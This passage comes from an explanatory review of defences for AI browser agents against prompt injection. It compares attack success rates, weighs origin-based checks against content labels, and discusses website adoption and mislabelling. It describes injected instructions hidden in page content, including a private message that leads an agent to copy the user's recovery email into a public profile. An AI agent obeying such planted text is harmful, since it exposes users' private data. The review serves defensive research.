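| None | 57.5% to 95.7% | 58.2% to 91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58.2% to 93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6% to 6.8% | 42.9% to 67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

Masking stopped every injected instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that used false data succeeded, depending on the model. SPIDES stopped these attacks because it records when an answer came from an untrusted source and prompts the user before the agent acts on it.

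SPIDES had the highest completion rate with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but agents without a defence completed more tasks with the other three models. Part of its advantage with Opus 5.5 came from fewer refusals and had little to do with attacks. The model provider's safety filters blocked some responses when the agent could read login details, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the details.

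SOPGuard is designed to stop private data from leaking between origins, but only 17 of the 56 attacks in the test were meant to cause such a leak. This mostly explains its poor result. The other attacks were meant to cause unwanted actions or leaks within one site. If SOPGuard had stopped the 17 cross-origin attacks and nothing else, 70% of the attacks would still have succeeded.

The 0% attack rate for SPIDES is more impressive than a model's low attack rate, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting anything. But it assumes an ideal user who refuses every request that an attacker has influenced, and Yan's participants often approved actions they hadn't asked for. SPIDES produced 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, so real users would have more chances to make a mistake.

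The test also used correct labels, and its agents read pages as text instead of screenshots. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as an agent with no defence.

### Does the same-origin policy need restoring?

SOPGuard is meant to restore the same-origin policy for agents. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring it is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users, and they support each point with a MicroNet case.

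Asking the user only when data moves between origins isn't sufficient, because data can leak within one site. In one example, a private message on a social network contains an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. The address and the profile have the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked the user, and the leak happened in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but blocked it from clicking "Save" because the agent had read an untrusted message. This prevented the leak every time.

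They argue that it isn't necessary because many transfers between sites are harmless. In the earlier example of the discounted speaker, SOPGuard interrupted every run, but SPIDES didn't need to ask the user in 21 of the 25.

One argument for SOPGuard is that it protects against accidental leaks between trusted sites, which SPIDES mostly does not. Suppose an agent reads the user's bank balance and mistakenly includes it in a post on a forum the user also trusts. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, SPIDES would let it publish the post. SOPGuard would ask the user first, because the balance came from another origin.

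SOPGuard also works on today's websites, because the browser can always identify a page's origin, while SPIDES can do little for a site without labels. SOPGuard interrupted the user less often when both systems ran in their normal settings. But when the researchers held both to the same security guarantees, SPIDES generally completed more tasks with few prompts.

Zverev and colleagues are right that origins alone can't protect the user, but that isn't a reason for a browser to ignore them. SPIDES itself uses origins to describe who may read private data, and it relies on the ordinary same-origin policy to keep scripts in one frame from accessing another. Until sites publish labels, a check like SOPGuard's is probably the better way to prevent leaks between sites, combined with other limits on what the agent can do within each site.

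### Will enough websites take part?

The main objection to all four designs is that websites are slow to adopt security features. Iqbal gives this as a reason not to rely on the designs, and cites the slow and incomplete adoption of Content Security Policy, an established feature. Sites were also slow at first to adopt protection against clickjacking.

Supporters of labels also cite Content Security Policy as evidence that websites can give browsers security rules to enforce. Some sites have indeed written such rules for years, but critics are also right that a user can't count on any particular site having good ones.

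Marking untrusted content may be manageable for a large site. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, because one rule can cover every comment. They also cite research showing that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so labels on fairly few sites could cover much of what people do online. SPIDES requires more work, because the operator must also decide who may read each piece of private data.

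In 2025, Meng and colleagues thought websites were unlikely to offer functions for agents soon, noting that encrypted connections took about two decades to reach most sites. WebMCP has spread faster than that comparison suggests. Farolino reports that by 6 August 2026, pages in the Chrome trial had registered JavaScript functions more than 172 million times. That figure counts registrations rather than websites, since a page can register its functions every time it loads. Shopify was using WebMCP on a large number of shops, which shows that one company can bring in many sites at once.

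Shops have a commercial reason to offer these functions, because an agent may buy more from a shop it can use easily. They have less reason to write labels, which protect customers but don't obviously bring in sales. A retailer that wants to keep agents out, as Amazon has tried to do, has even less reason to write labels for them. Browser makers might have to offer something in return for labels, such as fewer interruptions on properly labelled sites.

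SPIDES's default weakens site operators' incentive to label their content. It treats unlabelled content on a listed site as trusted and public, so a site that labels nothing triggers few prompts, and the user gets little protection. Treating unlabelled content as untrusted would be safer, but the user would then have to approve many ordinary steps.

### What happens when a label is wrong

Nikolić and colleagues also tested masking with one important label missing, which left the description of a GitLab issue, where the attacks were, visible. The attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a simple warning. The test was small, with an uncertainty of about five percentage points for masking and eight for the warning, so it is unclear whether masking kept any advantage.

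Once the error removed the guarantee, safety depended on Sonnet 4 resisting the instruction. A weaker model might have done much worse. But a missing label on text that no attacker can change would have made no difference, so an operator should start by labeling the places where strangers can write.

Software could help find the untrusted areas of a page. Nikolić and colleagues had a model identify them from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the model. Of the groups of elements that people had labelled untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Its labels are useful as a first draft, but one missed group might contain every comment on the site.

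Iqbal points out that even a careful site operator can't label everything in advance, because third-party scripts keep changing the page. INTACT's record of authorship could cover these changes, and the site's labels would identify the user comments that INTACT misses. Nobody has yet tested INTACT and site labels together.

Companies' internal websites may be the easiest place to start. Meng and colleagues note that businesses tend to adopt browser agents early and that their administrators already set rules for employees' browsers. A company that runs its own personnel system could label the salary records, require employees to use a browser that enforces the labels, and correct mistakes without waiting for other websites.
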